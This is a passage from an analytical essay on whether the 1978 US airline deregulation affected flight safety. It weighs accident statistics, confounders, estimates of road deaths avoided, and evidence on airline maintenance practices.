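McKenzie and Shughart expected to find that deregulation had made flying more dangerous. They studied deaths on scheduled domestic flights from 1972 to 1986, controlling for the long-term trend, the amount of flying and the numbers of air traffic controllers and safety inspectors. They found no significant effect of deregulation, but they also found no significant relationship between miles flown and deaths. More flying almost certainly causes more deaths if nothing else changes, so fifteen years of data were probably too noisy to show even that effect. Their failure to find an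 effect of deregulation is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

Accident rates in the most recent years, 1987 to 1990, were slightly above the trend, but Rose cautioned that four years were not enough to tell whether this was chance. It was also unclear why deregulation would take ten years to have an effect.

### Extending the earlier trend

Savage also fitted a trend to the 1960–78 figures alone and extended it to compare with later years. Accidents per departure leveled off after 1978 and were far above the trend line by 1996. Deaths per passenger-mile stayed close to their trend line until the mid-1990s, when five crashes in three years killed everyone or almost everyone aboard.

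The choice of baseline probably explains part of the disagreement between this result and Rose's. Savage's figures show how quickly the large airlines' record changed in each decade:

| Decade | Accidents per departure (% a year) | Fatal accidents per departure (% a year) | Deaths per passenger-mile (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | −0.4 | −2.2 | −3.7 |
| 1960s | −5.6 | −3.9 | −14.1 |
| 1970s | −8.2 | −7.9 | −7.4 |
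| 1980s | −2.1 | +0.6 | −16.4 |
| 1990s | +0.8 | −13.4 | +32.8 |

Accidents per departure barely fell in the 1950s. Rose's data begin in 1955 and include some of those slow years, so the trend is less steep and easier for the record after 1978 to match. Savage's trend line begins in 1960 and reflects only the two decades of fast improvement. If the 1970s' pace had continued for another 18 years, the accident rate would have fallen by 79 percent.

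Projecting a trend also becomes less certain the further it is extended. If the true decline before 1978 was 6 percent a year and an analyst estimates 7 percent, the actual rate will be 21 percent above the predicted one after 18 years, even if the trend hasn't changed. Savage's comparison gives no margin of error, whereas the regressions allow for chance. The gap in accidents is large enough to take seriously, but the comparison isn't a formal test.

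The trend in the 1990s depended on the measure. Fatal accidents per departure fell by 13.4 percent a year while deaths per passenger-mile rose by 32.8 percent a year, because there were fewer fatal crashes but some were exceptionally deadly. Savage warns that those crashes distort the death figures for both the 1980s and the 1990s, and gives a combined decline of 4.3 percent a year for the two decades.

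### How accidents can level off while deaths keep falling

If the flights that have accidents carry about as many passengers as other flights, the two measures are related as follows:

deaths per passenger-mile ≈ accidents per departure × share of passengers who die in an accident ÷ miles per flight

Deaths per mile can therefore fall with no change in the accident rate if flights get longer or accidents become easier to survive. Both happened. Savage reports that the average trip grew from 825 miles in 1978 to 990 in the mid-1990s, which by itself would lower deaths per mile by 17 percent. The average accident killed 80 percent of the passengers aboard in the 1950s but less than 40 percent by the 1990s.

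Even after the crashes of 1994–96, a passenger's risk of death per mile was half what it had been in 1980. If the accident rate was constant, longer trips explain only part of that fall, and the share of passengers who died in an average accident must have fallen by about 40 percent to explain the rest.

Critics of deregulation emphasize the accident rate and argue that safety stopped improving once airlines had to compete on price. They say the aviation system of 1996 was much like that of 1980. Supporters emphasize the death rate, which kept falling at roughly its old pace for more than a decade. Savage accepts that accidents leveled off but blames a lack of new safety technology, and thinks it "a stretch" to say that deregulation caused that.

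Accidents per departure are a better measure of whether airlines became less careful than the death rate, which falls when trips get longer even if no one takes more care. The critics are therefore right that the plateau in accidents that began around 1980 needs explaining, but the plateau alone does not show what caused it. Accident counts also miss the benefit of more people surviving crashes.

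### Why fatal accidents reveal so little

Fatal airline accidents are so rare that even a large change in risk can be invisible for years. Savage gives a rate of 0.34 fatal accidents per million departures for large airlines in 1992–96, when they flew about 8 million departures a year. Over five years we would expect:

0.34 × 8 × 5 = 13.6 fatal accidents

If accidents happen independently, the number in any period follows a Poisson distribution, and its standard deviation is the square root of the expected number. Here the standard deviation is about 3.7, so anything from 10 to 17 fatal accidents would be unremarkable. If the risk rose by 25 percent, the expected number would rise to 17, still within that range. In a single year we would expect 2.7 fatal accidents, but about one year in seven would have five or more by chance alone.

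Comparing two periods is harder still, because both counts are uncertain. An analyst who compared five years at the old risk with five years at a risk 25 percent higher, using the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, would detect the difference less than one time in ten. Even if the risk had doubled, they would detect it only a little more than half the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 25 percent rise, they would need about a century of data from each period.

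Which flights are included can matter as much as the effect being measured. The NTSB's *Accidents, Fatalities, and Rates, 1989 through 2008*, which includes nonscheduled flights such as charters, lists 17 fatal accidents for 1992–96. We would expect the same number after a 25 percent rise in Savage's rate, which excludes those flights.

Total accidents are much more informative than fatal ones. Savage's rate of 2.98 per million departures implies about 119 accidents in five years, with a standard deviation of 11. A 25 percent rise would add 30 accidents. An analyst would need about 12 years of data both before and after 1978 to have the same 80 percent chance of detecting that rise. This is another reason to take the plateau in total accidents more seriously than the lack of a clear change in fatal ones.

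These calculations assume that the risk is constant within each period, but it was falling before 1978. An analyst therefore also has to estimate the trend, which makes a change harder to detect. The regressions partly make up for this by using three or four decades of data. Their results suggest that a very large, lasting increase in risk is unlikely, but they cannot rule out a moderate one.

### The record since the 1990s

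Fatal accidents became much rarer after the period that these economists studied, while total accidents changed less.

| Year | Departures (millions) | Accidents | Accidents per million departures | Fatal accidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 5.5 | 19 | 3.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1985 | 6.3 | 21 | 3.3 | 7 | 526 |
| 1990 | 8.1 | 24 | 3.0 | 6 | 39 |
| 1995 | 8.5 | 36 | 4.3 | 3 | 168 |
| 2000 | 11.5 | 56 | 4.9 | 3 | 92 |
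| 2005 | 11.1 | 40 | 3.6 | 3 | 22 |
| 2010 | 9.6 | 28 | 2.9 | 1 | 2 |

These figures come from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, which warns that the data before and after 1997 are hard to compare. In March 1997 the government moved aircraft with 10 or more seats from the commuter rules to the large-airline rules, so many commuter flights entered the count. Recorded departures rose from 8.2 million in 1996 to 10.3 million in 1997.

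The fall in fatal accidents is too large to be due to chance. The NTSB recorded 26 in 1989–93. The same rate per departure would have produced about 36 in 2004–08, but there were 10. The 1997 change, which added commuter airlines to the figures, is unlikely to explain this, since those airlines had a higher rate of fatal accidents and should have made the later figures worse.

Airline safety continued to improve. The Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020) reports 71 fatal accidents in 1983–2000 and 23 in 2001–17. The total accident rate fell less, from 0.251 to 0.181 per 100,000 flight hours. A chart of NTSB data by Voronoi, a data-graphics site, shows no fatal accidents on major airlines in nine of the 13 years from 2011 to 2023. In 2024, no one died in an accident involving a scheduled US airline, according to the National Safety Council's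 *Airplane Crashes*.

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter collided with American Airlines flight 5342 near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. No US crash had killed as many as 50 people since a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo in February 2009 (Fortune, 2025). The collision was the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

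The NTSB put most of the responsibility on the government. The FAA had designed a helicopter route that passed directly beneath the path of landing airliners, and it had not acted on data showing repeated close encounters. The Army did not monitor flight data from its helicopters near major airports, so it did not notice how often they flew too high. Heavy traffic also left controllers less able to spot the conflict. In Moses and Savage's terms, these are failures of oversight and infrastructure, not of an airline's spending on safety.

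Other airports had also had many less serious warnings. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports about 1,700 runway incursions a year since 2022, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person was on a runway when it should not have been. Over five years, 26 incursions were narrowly avoided collisions and another 52 had significant potential to become one. Chance would change a total this large by only 2 or 3 percent a year, but most incursions are minor, so a change in the total might not mean a change in the risk of a disaster.

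The 1978 Act was in force both in 2024, when scheduled airlines had no deaths, and in 2025, when one collision killed 67 people, so it cannot explain the difference between those years. IATA (2026), the international airlines' trade association, notes that a single accident noticeably changes even the worldwide figures, which cover nearly 40 million flights a year.

The long-run improvement is not good evidence for the Act either. We would need to know how safe airlines would have become if regulation had continued, and a trend from before 1978 is a poor guide to conditions almost fifty years later. Safety also improved worldwide, mostly at airlines whose domestic fares and routes the Act never covered. IATA counts one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–25.

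## Separating deregulation from everything else that changed

American aviation changed in many ways after 1978, and deregulation caused only some of those changes. To estimate deregulation's effect on safety, an analyst has to remove the effects of changes that would have happened anyway, but keep the effects of changes that deregulation caused. A change is a confounder if it would have happened even if Congress had kept the Civil Aeronautics Board and it affected either safety or how analysts measure safety.

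### Changes that would have happened anyway

Better technology is probably the largest confounder. Moses and Savage attribute most of the fall in accidents to 40 years of technical progress in aircraft and air traffic control, which also made flying safer in Europe. Anyone who simply compares the years before and after 1978 credits deregulation with this progress.

The bias reverses when an analyst extends the trend of the 1960s and 1970s past 1978. That trend includes the safety gains from the arrival of jets, which could happen only once. As Savage notes, Boeing 727s and DC-9s were still the main aircraft in the domestic fleet in 1996, and air traffic control technology had not changed in 16 years. Extending the trend means assuming further gains as large as those from the first jets, a standard that airlines might have missed under any system of regulation.

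Critics could reply that deregulation slowed technological progress by leaving airlines too little money for new aircraft, which would make the slowdown an effect of deregulation and not a confounder. Savage doubts this, arguing that cheaper fuel after 1980 made it sensible to keep older, less efficient jets, and that aviation experts still disagreed about whether the newest jets were safer. The FAA's plan to modernize air traffic control ran years late, but growing traffic should have increased the money available for it. This defense is reasonable, but it rests on judgment rather than data.

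The stricter commuter rules of 1978, which raised standards for pilots, training and maintenance, also make deregulation look better than it was. Passenger deaths on commuter airlines fell from 2.65 per million boardings in 1970–78 to 1.27 in 1979–85, according to Oster and Zorn. The rules seem to have been largely responsible. The rate fell from 13.32 to 4.08 at airlines outside the top 50, but only from 0.69 to 0.67 at the 20 largest, which had probably adopted many of the new procedures already. Most of the improvement also came from fewer deaths due to equipment failure, pilot error and weather, the dangers the rules addressed.

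Looking at a longer period, Savage gives more credit to better aircraft. Turboprops, which are more reliable than piston-engine planes, made up 23 percent of the commuter fleet in 1978 and 72 percent in 1994. Airlines bought them because growing traffic required larger planes. Deregulation caused some of that growth, so it may deserve some of the credit.

The controllers' strike creates the opposite bias. In August 1981 the government fired most of the country's air traffic controllers for striking illegally. Five years later traffic had reached record levels, but there were still about 2,000 fewer controllers than at the time of the strike, according to GAO's *S. 2417 and the Status of FAA's Controller and Inspector Work Forces*. If the shortage made flying more dangerous, a before-and-after comparison would make deregulation look worse for safety than it was.

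There is little sign that the 1981 air traffic controllers' strike increased accidents. Oster and Zorn found that accidents on established jet airlines caused mainly by air traffic control fell from 0.26 per million departures in 1970–78 to 0.11 in 1979–85. However, the later rate is based on only about three accidents, and more than a third of that period came before the strike.

GAO reports that the airline industry's finances in the early 1980s were the worst in its history as competition drove fares down, but a recession also reduced revenue and fuel prices raised costs. If financial trouble makes airlines less safe, a simple comparison would count some harm from the recession and fuel prices as an effect of deregulation. But a recession also reduces traffic, which could make flying safer, so the direction of the bias is uncertain. GAO concluded in 1987 that slow growth, fuel prices and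 the strike had together obscured the full effect of deregulation.

Longer trips bias only comparisons of deaths per mile, in deregulation's favor.

| Change | Effect on a simple before-and-after comparison |
|---|---|
| Better jets and air traffic control | Makes deregulation look safer |
| Stricter commuter rules | Makes deregulation look safer, mainly on small airlines |
| Controllers' strike | Makes deregulation look more dangerous, if it had any effect |
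| Recession and fuel prices | Uncertain, probably more dangerous |
| Longer trips | Makes deregulation look safer, but only per mile |

### Indirect effects of deregulation

An analyst can remove a confounder by controlling for it, which means comparing cases where it is the same, but controlling for something that deregulation caused gives a misleading answer. Suppose jets have 0.4 deaths per million boardings and commuter airlines have 1.2, and neither rate changes after deregulation. If deregulation forces 10 million passengers a year to switch from jets to commuter airlines, about eight more will die each year. An analyst who compared jets only with jets and commuter airlines only with each other would find no change.

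That comparison would still help show whether competition makes an airline less careful, but it would be the wrong way to find out whether deregulation made passengers less safe.

Once airlines could choose their routes, many moved their jets to busier ones, and passengers in small towns had to switch to commuter airlines. Oster and Zorn identified 55 communities where this happened between 1978 and 1986. In 1979–85, commuter airlines as a group had more than three times as many deaths per boarding as jets, but this comparison exaggerates the added risk for two reasons.

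One is that large commuter airlines provided most of the replacement service, and their death rate was about half the commuter average. The other is that jets had often stopped at several small towns on the way to a major airport. On the 60 routes that Oster and Zorn studied, the average number of intermediate stops fell from 0.59 to 0.30. Rose uses their figures to compare the risk of a whole trip:

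- Jet: 0.38 deaths per million boardings × 1.59 takeoffs = 0.60 deaths per million trips
- Large commuter airline: 0.67 × 1.30 = 0.87 deaths per million trips

By this estimate, the switch raised a passenger's risk by about 45 percent. Oster and Zorn estimate 1.9 to 2.3 deaths per million passenger trips by car on these routes, so people who had previously driven to the airport became safer.

Deregulation could have added takeoffs to the average trip, because airlines began to route more passengers through hubs, the large airports where they change planes. Rose cites Borenstein's finding that passengers changed planes on 27.3 percent of trips in 1978 and 32.8 percent in 1990. If those trips took two flights each and all other trips took one, the average trip would have gone from 1.273 flights to 1.328, an increase of 4.3 percent. Accidents per departure fell by 54 percent between the decade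 before deregulation and the decade after it, so accidents per trip would have fallen by 52 percent. The fall per trip may have been larger than this, because flights with several intermediate stops became less common.

### More airlines and fewer inspectors

Deregulation also gave safety inspectors more work. The number of large jet airlines rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985, while inspectors per airline fell from 4 to 1.5, according to figures Moses and Savage cite. The FAA also had to recertify about 4,000 small operators under the new commuter rules. It prioritized certification and later admitted it had mostly neglected routine inspections.

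The number of inspectors per airline probably exaggerates the problem, because many of the new airlines were small. According to GAO, the number of scheduled airlines grew from about 250 to 325 between 1978 and 1985, and their fleets grew by 23 percent. But budget pressure reduced the number of inspector positions from 1,748 in 1981 to 1,494 in 1983, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA Airline Safety Inspections Inadequate, GAO Report Says*. GAO also studied four airlines with maintenance or operating problems that routine inspections had missed or left uncorrected for long periods.

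Official investigations partly blamed poor FAA oversight for the Air Florida crash in 1982 and several commuter crashes in 1985. Savage thinks inspection was clearly inadequate between 1978 and 1984, but finds nothing unusual in the overall accident record for those years. Any harm from poor inspection was therefore either small or hard to distinguish from chance.

The FAA began to rebuild its inspection force in 1984, but GAO reports that new inspectors needed two to four years to become fully effective. GAO later found that inspections were still falling short in fiscal 1990, when inspectors spent 23 percent of their time on them instead of the required 36 percent. That year, 1,306 of about 3,600 airlines did not receive all their required annual inspections, although all but 31 of those 1,306 were air taxis, which fly small aircraft on unscheduled routes.

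Any resulting harm would be a type II change, which Moses and Savage blame on the government. FAA staff numbers had been falling since the early 1970s, which partly supports them, because some shortage of inspectors would probably have occurred even without deregulation. But the shortage would have mattered less if inspectors had still had only 60 established jet airlines to oversee. The growth in airlines and the cuts in staff each made the other's effects worse, so the harm can't be neatly divided between them.

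Moses and Savage also observe that governments that favor deregulation often favor restraint in public spending. If the two policies tend to come together, weaker oversight is a foreseeable result of deregulation, and the resulting harm counts against deregulation even if competition alone would not have caused it.

Airports also became more crowded. Departures rose by 44 percent between 1978 and 1987, but the country opened no major new airport between 1973 and 1995. Moses and Savage cite a 41 percent rise in reported midair near-collisions per departure from 1980 to 1987. McKenzie's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* (1991) notes that the annual number of reports then fell to 456 in 1990, below the 504 of 1978. FAA employees told McKenzie that pilots report more near-collisions when the news media are paying attention to them. The evidence that congestion made flying more dangerous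 is therefore weak.

### Savage's estimate of lives lost and saved

Savage combines several of these effects to estimate how many deaths deregulation caused or prevented each year. For large airlines, the estimate starts from 17.7 deaths per million departures in 1992–96.

| Effect of deregulation | Main assumptions | Change in deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| New entrants | 145,000 departures a year, with accidents 50% more common | +1.3 |
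| Financial stress | 960,000 departures a year, with accidents 14.8% more common | +2.5 |
| Commuter airlines replacing jets | 8.5 million to 20.2 million boardings a year | +5.2 to +8 |
| Less driving | 2.2% fewer miles driven between cities | −205 to −307 |
| Net effect | | −193 to −298 |

The calculation for new entrants is 0.145 × 17.7 × 0.50 = 1.3. The 0.50 comes from Savage's comparison of accidents and incidents in 1991–95. Most of those events killed no one, so the estimate assumes that deaths rise in proportion to much less serious events.

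For financial stress, the calculation is 0.96 × 17.7 × 0.148 = 2.5. About 12 percent of large airlines' departures were on airlines that had recently been in bankruptcy. Savage applies Rose's estimate of how much the accident rate rises when an airline's operating margin is far below average. Three-quarters of Rose's data came from before deregulation, and Rose did not find the link between margins and accidents at the largest airlines. Savage also counts all of the financial distress as an effect of deregulation, although some airlines would have struggled anyway.

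The commuter estimate is the largest of the three. Savage raises the jet rate by 22 percent to allow for extra stops, then multiplies the difference in risk by the number of passengers who had to switch.

| Years | Commuter deaths per million boardings | Adjusted jet deaths per million boardings | Boardings switched per year (millions) | Extra deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–84 | 1.15 | 0.17 | 8.5 | 8 |
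| 1985–89 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 8.5–14.2 | 5–9 |
| 1990–96 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 8.5–20.2 | 3–7 |

The lower estimates assume that the number of passengers who had to switch stayed at its early-1980s level. The higher ones assume that without deregulation, commuter airlines would have kept the 0.5 percent share of air travel they had in the mid-1970s.

Both versions use the average death rate for small commuter aircraft, but larger and safer commuter airlines provided most of the replacement service. Based on Rose's figures for whole trips, there would be about two extra deaths a year if 8.5 million passengers switched, not eight. Savage may therefore have considerably overestimated this effect, at least for the early 1980s.

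Adding the three effects gives 9 to 12 extra deaths a year in the air, roughly a tenth of the 110 or so passengers who died in a typical year. An increase that small would be almost impossible to detect in the accident record. The estimate leaves out any deaths caused by weak inspection or crowded airports, because Savage could not estimate them.

### How many drivers switched to planes

The number of road deaths avoided dominates Savage's total. It comes from Bylow and Savage (1991), in *The Effect of Airline Deregulation on Automobile Fatalities*, who used national data for 1965–88 and worked in four steps:

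1. They estimated that deregulation lowered real fares by 8.6 percent and increased the number of flights by 6.7 percent, after allowing for fuel prices, wages, aircraft size, trip length and the long-term trend.
2. They estimated how driving between cities responds to air travel. A 1 percent fall in air fares relative to gasoline prices reduced driving by about 0.18 percent, and a 1 percent increase in flights reduced it by about 0.09 percent.
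3. Combining these estimates gave a 2.2 percent reduction in driving between cities, or about 9.5 billion vehicle-miles a year.
4. They multiplied those miles by the road death rate. The national average rate gave 275 deaths avoided a year, and the higher rate for rural roads gave 400. They then cut both figures by about a quarter, to 205 and 307, because typical airline passengers are safer drivers than average.

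The evidence for some of these steps is weak. Neither of the estimates involving the number of flights was statistically significant. Without them, the reduction in driving would be about 1.5 percent, which implies roughly 145 to 220 deaths avoided a year. The effect of deregulation on fares was significant only at the 10 percent level.

Savage's total has two other problems, though neither comes close to reversing the result. First, it combines a road estimate for 1978–88 with estimates for new entrants and financial stress that describe the 1990s. Road deaths per mile fell 27 percent between 1978 and 1988, so each mile of driving avoided later would have saved fewer lives. Second, it omits the risk that former drivers faced in the air. If each car had carried two people, these travelers would have flown about 19 billion passenger-miles a year, which implies about five deaths a year at the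 airline death rate Savage uses.

In *The Impact of Airline Deregulation on Highway Safety*, McKenzie and Warner (1987) estimated that deregulation prevented about 1,700 road deaths a year, a much larger figure. Their model predicted driving from population, income, highway speeds and the cost of driving, and included a variable that marked the years after deregulation. Car travel in those years was 3.9 percent lower than the other factors predicted, and they attributed the whole difference to deregulation.

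Moses and Savage object that a variable marking the years after 1978 picks up anything unusual about those years, not only deregulation. For example, the oil shocks of the 1970s may have permanently changed how much people drove. Bylow and Savage reduced this problem by estimating the effect of deregulation through fares and flights, although their first step also used a variable marking the years from 1978 onward.

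Rose tested the larger estimate, McKenzie and Warner's, against the growth in air travel. It implies 43 billion fewer car miles a year, or 86 billion passenger-miles if each car carried two people. Total airline travel grew by only about 70 billion passenger-miles from 1975 to 1980 and 140 billion from 1975 to 1985. Former drivers would have to account for most of that growth, which Rose finds implausible. But an effect a fifth as large would still save more than 300 lives a year.

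McKenzie's own later work makes the 1,700 figure harder to believe. McKenzie estimated in 1991 that deregulation added 671 billion passenger-miles of air travel over 11 years, or about 61 billion a year. That is less than the 86 billion that former drivers alone would have had to fly for that figure to be right. The two numbers need not match exactly, since a family might fly somewhere other than where it would have driven, but the gap is large.

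McKenzie also offered a much more cautious estimate. Experts consulted by the FAA thought only 5 percent of the extra air travel caused by lower fares replaced car trips. Applying that share to the 671 billion passenger-miles gives about 34 billion fewer miles on the road and 298 deaths avoided over the whole period, or 27 a year.

Estimates of road deaths avoided range from 27 to 1,700 a year, mainly because economists disagree about how many new airline passengers would otherwise have driven. Bylow and Savage's estimate of 200 to 300 is the most credible, but the true number could easily be much lower. Even 27 is more than the 9 to 12 extra deaths in the air that Savage estimates, so deregulation probably saved lives overall unless weak inspection or congestion caused many deaths that Savage did not count.

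A family that flies instead of driving is safer even if the airline has become slightly less careful. The road deaths avoided are a reason to favor deregulation, but they are not evidence that competition made airlines invest more in safety. Only the estimates for new entrants and financial stress, together about four deaths a year, concern how carefully airlines operated. Savage derived both estimates from accident and incident rates rather than from what airlines spent.

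## Checking what airlines did with maintenance

Critics of deregulation predicted that airlines would cut maintenance, but accident rates are a poor test of that prediction. A struggling airline may still be using aircraft it bought, mechanics it trained and spare parts it stocked in better years. Savage therefore thinks that accidents may rise only some time after an airline cuts maintenance and training. A low accident rate in the early 1980s would not prove that airlines had kept up their maintenance.

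Lower spending on maintenance would not prove that airlines neglected it. If Kahn was right that regulated airlines supplied too much quality, some of the spending they cut may have been waste. The most useful evidence therefore covers both what airlines spent or did on maintenance and how reliably their aircraft worked.

### Maintenance as a share of costs

Maintenance fell from 14.5 percent of airlines' operating costs in 1978 to 10.3 percent in 1982, then recovered to 13.7 percent in 1986, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. This share also depends on every other cost, so the fall alone doesn't show that airlines cut maintenance as the critics predicted. Suppose an airline spends $100 million a year, including $14.5 million on maintenance and $20 million on fuel. If its fuel bill doubles and its other spending stays the same, maintenance drops to 12.1 percent of its costs.

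Fuel explains only part of the fall in maintenance's share of costs. Fuel's own share ranged from a low of 19.6 percent in 1986 to a high of 33.9 percent in 1980. Even if it was at the low in 1978 and the high in 1982, maintenance would still have fallen from 18.0 to 15.6 percent of non-fuel costs.

By 1986 most of the gap had closed. Travel agents' commissions had risen from 5.5 percent of costs in 1978 to almost 11 percent, which lowered the share of every other expense. Maintenance was about 19.7 percent of costs other than fuel and commissions in 1986, and at least 19.4 percent in 1978.

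Airlines probably cut maintenance spending around 1982, at least relative to their other spending. The Office of Technology Assessment found that maintenance spending usually follows profits, and that in hard times airlines do only the work FAA standards require. But the maintenance figures include refurbishing and remodeling, so some of the cuts may have had nothing to do with safety. The recession and high fuel prices also hurt profits in those years, so deregulation was not the only possible cause.

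### Spending per flight hour

Maintenance spending per hour on a single type of aircraft is a better measure because it does not depend on fuel prices or the mix of aircraft. The Office of Technology Assessment studied the eight major airlines that flew the Boeing 727-200, then the most common model, from 1976 to 1986. Maintenance costs per flight hour and per departure rose at all eight after 1982. Both reached their highest level of the decade in 1985 or 1986 at seven of the airlines, while at the eighth only costs per departure did. The office concluded that the major airlines had not unduly cut maintenance.

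This is good evidence against a lasting cut, but it does not show that airlines became more careful. The data include only two full years before deregulation, and many of the 727s were getting older, and older aircraft need more repairs. GAO expected new FAA rules on aging aircraft to add an average of $600 million a year to the industry's $6.7 billion maintenance bill. The rules would affect about 1,400 of the country's 4,100 planes over four years.

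Older aircraft can need more maintenance and still fail more often, so higher spending can go with worse safety. Suppose one airline flies new jets, spends $500 per flight hour on maintenance and has two mechanical failures per 10,000 hours. Another flies old jets, spends $700 and has three. Comparing them suggests that maintenance causes failures, even though each airline would have more failures if it spent less. The same misleading pattern appears when an airline spends more because its aircraft have been breaking down.

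Studies of major US airlines have nevertheless found that higher maintenance spending goes with better safety. *The effect of line maintenance activity on airline safety quality* (Rhoades, Reynolds and colleagues, 2005) reported this result, as did *Service and safety quality in US airlines* (Rhoades and Waguespack), which used data beginning in 1987. Aging fleets should produce the opposite correlation, so these findings are some evidence that maintenance spending helps. But a profitable airline can afford both more maintenance and newer aircraft, which would produce the same correlation even if the extra maintenance did not improve safety.

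Rhoades and colleagues also linked higher spending to more line maintenance, the routine checks and repairs that keep aircraft in service between major overhauls. That result is hard to interpret because mechanics may make more repairs when they are more careful or when more parts break.

### How long airlines ran their engines

Engine records show more directly what airlines did. *Did Deregulation Affect Aircraft Engine Maintenance?* (Kennet, 1993) used engine histories from the manufacturer Pratt & Whitney. The histories covered 42 engines at seven airlines, according to Rose. After deregulation, airlines ran their engines significantly longer between major overhauls, but deregulation did not make the engines more likely to shut down in flight.

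Kennet analyzed the time between overhauls with a duration model. Such a model estimates the chance that an engine goes in for overhaul in the next hour, given how long it has already run. A common form is:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(b × D + c × X)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline chance after t hours, D again marks the years after deregulation, and X stands for other influences on when engines are overhauled. If b were −0.3, an engine after deregulation would be 26 percent less likely to go in for overhaul in the next hour than one with the same running time before deregulation. Duration models can also use data on engines that had not reached their next overhaul when the records ended.

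For shutdowns, Kennet used a logit model, which suits events that either happen or do not. If p is the probability of a shutdown in a given period, the model is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × D + c × X

This form keeps p between 0 and 1. A positive b would mean shutdowns became more likely after deregulation, but Kennet found no such increase.

*A Structural Model of Aircraft Engine Maintenance* (Kennet 1994) suggests that competition led airlines to time their overhauls more efficiently. It tests this idea by fitting a model to 42 Pratt & Whitney engine histories. In the model, maintenance staff repeatedly choose between running an engine longer, which risks failure, and paying for an overhaul, which restores it to like-new condition. They pick the option with the lower expected cost, including future costs. The model fit what airlines did after deregulation, but not what they did before.

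A simplified example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose an overhaul costs $320,000 and a shutdown costs $1 million. An engine that runs for T thousand hours between overhauls has an average of 0.005 × T² shutdowns in that time. The cost per thousand hours, in millions of dollars, is then:

0.32/T + 0.005 × T

| Hours between overhauls | Overhaul cost per 1,000 hours | Shutdown cost per 1,000 hours | Total | Shutdowns per 100,000 hours |
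|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $64,000 | $25,000 | $89,000 | 2.5 |
| 8,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 | 4.0 |
| 11,300 | $28,300 | $56,500 | $84,800 | 5.7 |

The total is lowest at 8,000 hours. An airline that had been overhauling its engines every 5,000 hours would save about 10 percent by waiting until 8,000, but it would have 60 percent more shutdowns. If airlines had simply stopped overhauling engines too early, we would expect somewhat more shutdowns. Kennet found no increase, perhaps because the extra hours added little risk, engines or repairs improved, or the sample was too small to show the change.

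An airline that expected to pay only half the cost of a shutdown would wait about 11,300 hours. Its behavior would fit a cost-minimizing model just as well, so the good fit after 1978 does not show that airlines chose the right interval.

The small sample is a serious limitation because shutdowns, like fatal accidents, are rare. Both studies also rely on engines from one manufacturer, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Pratt & Whitney had an interest in making its engines look reliable, but it had that interest both before and after 1978.

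Data from the whole US fleet partly make up for the small sample. The Office of Technology Assessment found that by the mid-1980s, engine shutdown rates for 727s, 737s and DC-9s had fallen to about half their mid-1970s level. Better engines may explain much of that fall, but the fall is hard to reconcile with widespread neglect of maintenance.

### Accidents that began with equipment failure

If airlines had neglected maintenance, accidents due to mechanical or electrical failure should have become more common relative to other accidents. Oster and Zorn, two academics at Indiana University, used NTSB summaries to sort accidents by their main contributing factor. This table gives their results for established jet airlines, in accidents per million departures:

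| Main factor | 1970–78 | 1979–85 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment failure | 1.49 | 0.43 | −71% |
| Seatbelt not fastened | 1.49 | 0.68 | −54% |
| Weather | 0.82 | 0.33 | −60% |
| Pilot error | 0.54 | 0.21 | −61% |
| Air traffic control, ground crew or private aircraft | 0.59 | 0.26 | −56% |
| Other | 0.39 | 0.50 | +28% |
| All accidents | 5.28 | 2.42 | −54% |

Accidents that did not begin with equipment failure fell by 47 percent, considerably less than those that did. Rose notes that Morrison and Winston reached broadly similar conclusions about fatal accidents using the NTSB's findings on causes.

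One weakness of the comparison is that Oster and Zorn counted every equipment failure, whether or not better maintenance could have prevented it. A mechanic might have found a cracked part, but not a fault in a tire that showed no excessive wear. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better aircraft design.

Second, the "other" category includes up to nine accidents from 1984 and 1985 that the NTSB had not finished investigating, and the later rate for equipment failure is based on only about 12 accidents. If all nine unfinished cases were equipment failures, which is an extreme assumption, that rate would have fallen by about 49 percent instead of 71, slightly less than the rate for other accidents. We can be confident that accidents due to equipment failure fell sharply, but less confident that they fell faster than other accidents.

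Fatal accidents are even weaker evidence about maintenance. The Office of Technology Assessment found that component failures started 35 percent of accidents on large scheduled passenger airlines but only 18 percent of fatal ones. Of the fatal accidents that began with a component failure between 1975 and 1986, only the 1979 DC-10 crash in Chicago involved an aircraft that had become impossible to fly.

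### What pilots and mechanics reported

Many pilots thought maintenance had worsened. Savage reports a 1986 survey of members of their union, the Air Line Pilots Association. About half said their aircraft had too many postponed repairs, and about half thought their aircraft had become less airworthy since deregulation. Ten percent said their airline frequently pressured them to fly without working equipment that the rules required, and another 40 percent said this happened sometimes.

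The union had an interest in criticizing deregulation, which threatened its members' pay. Continental Airlines used its 1983 bankruptcy to cancel its union contracts, and American Airlines began paying new employees much less than existing ones. The answers about pressure to fly are more convincing than the general opinions because they concern pilots' own experience. But a single survey in 1986 can't show whether airlines had put less pressure on pilots before 1978.

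In a later analysis of the answers, Moses and Savage found that pilots at airlines that had lost money between 1980 and 1985 were more likely to believe that deregulation had harmed safety, and much more likely to say that maintenance had declined. This could mean that struggling airlines cut maintenance. But those airlines also had the most reason to cut pay, and pilots angry about pay cuts may have judged their airlines more harshly.

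The Office of Technology Assessment, which worked for Congress and had no stake in airline wages, found similar problems. Pilots and mechanics told the office they felt pressure to overlook mechanical faults to avoid delays. One pilot said an airline used computer checks to identify pilots who recorded many faults, then made them justify their reports to the chief pilot. In 1987, FAA inspectors found that a few airlines had improperly postponed repairs.

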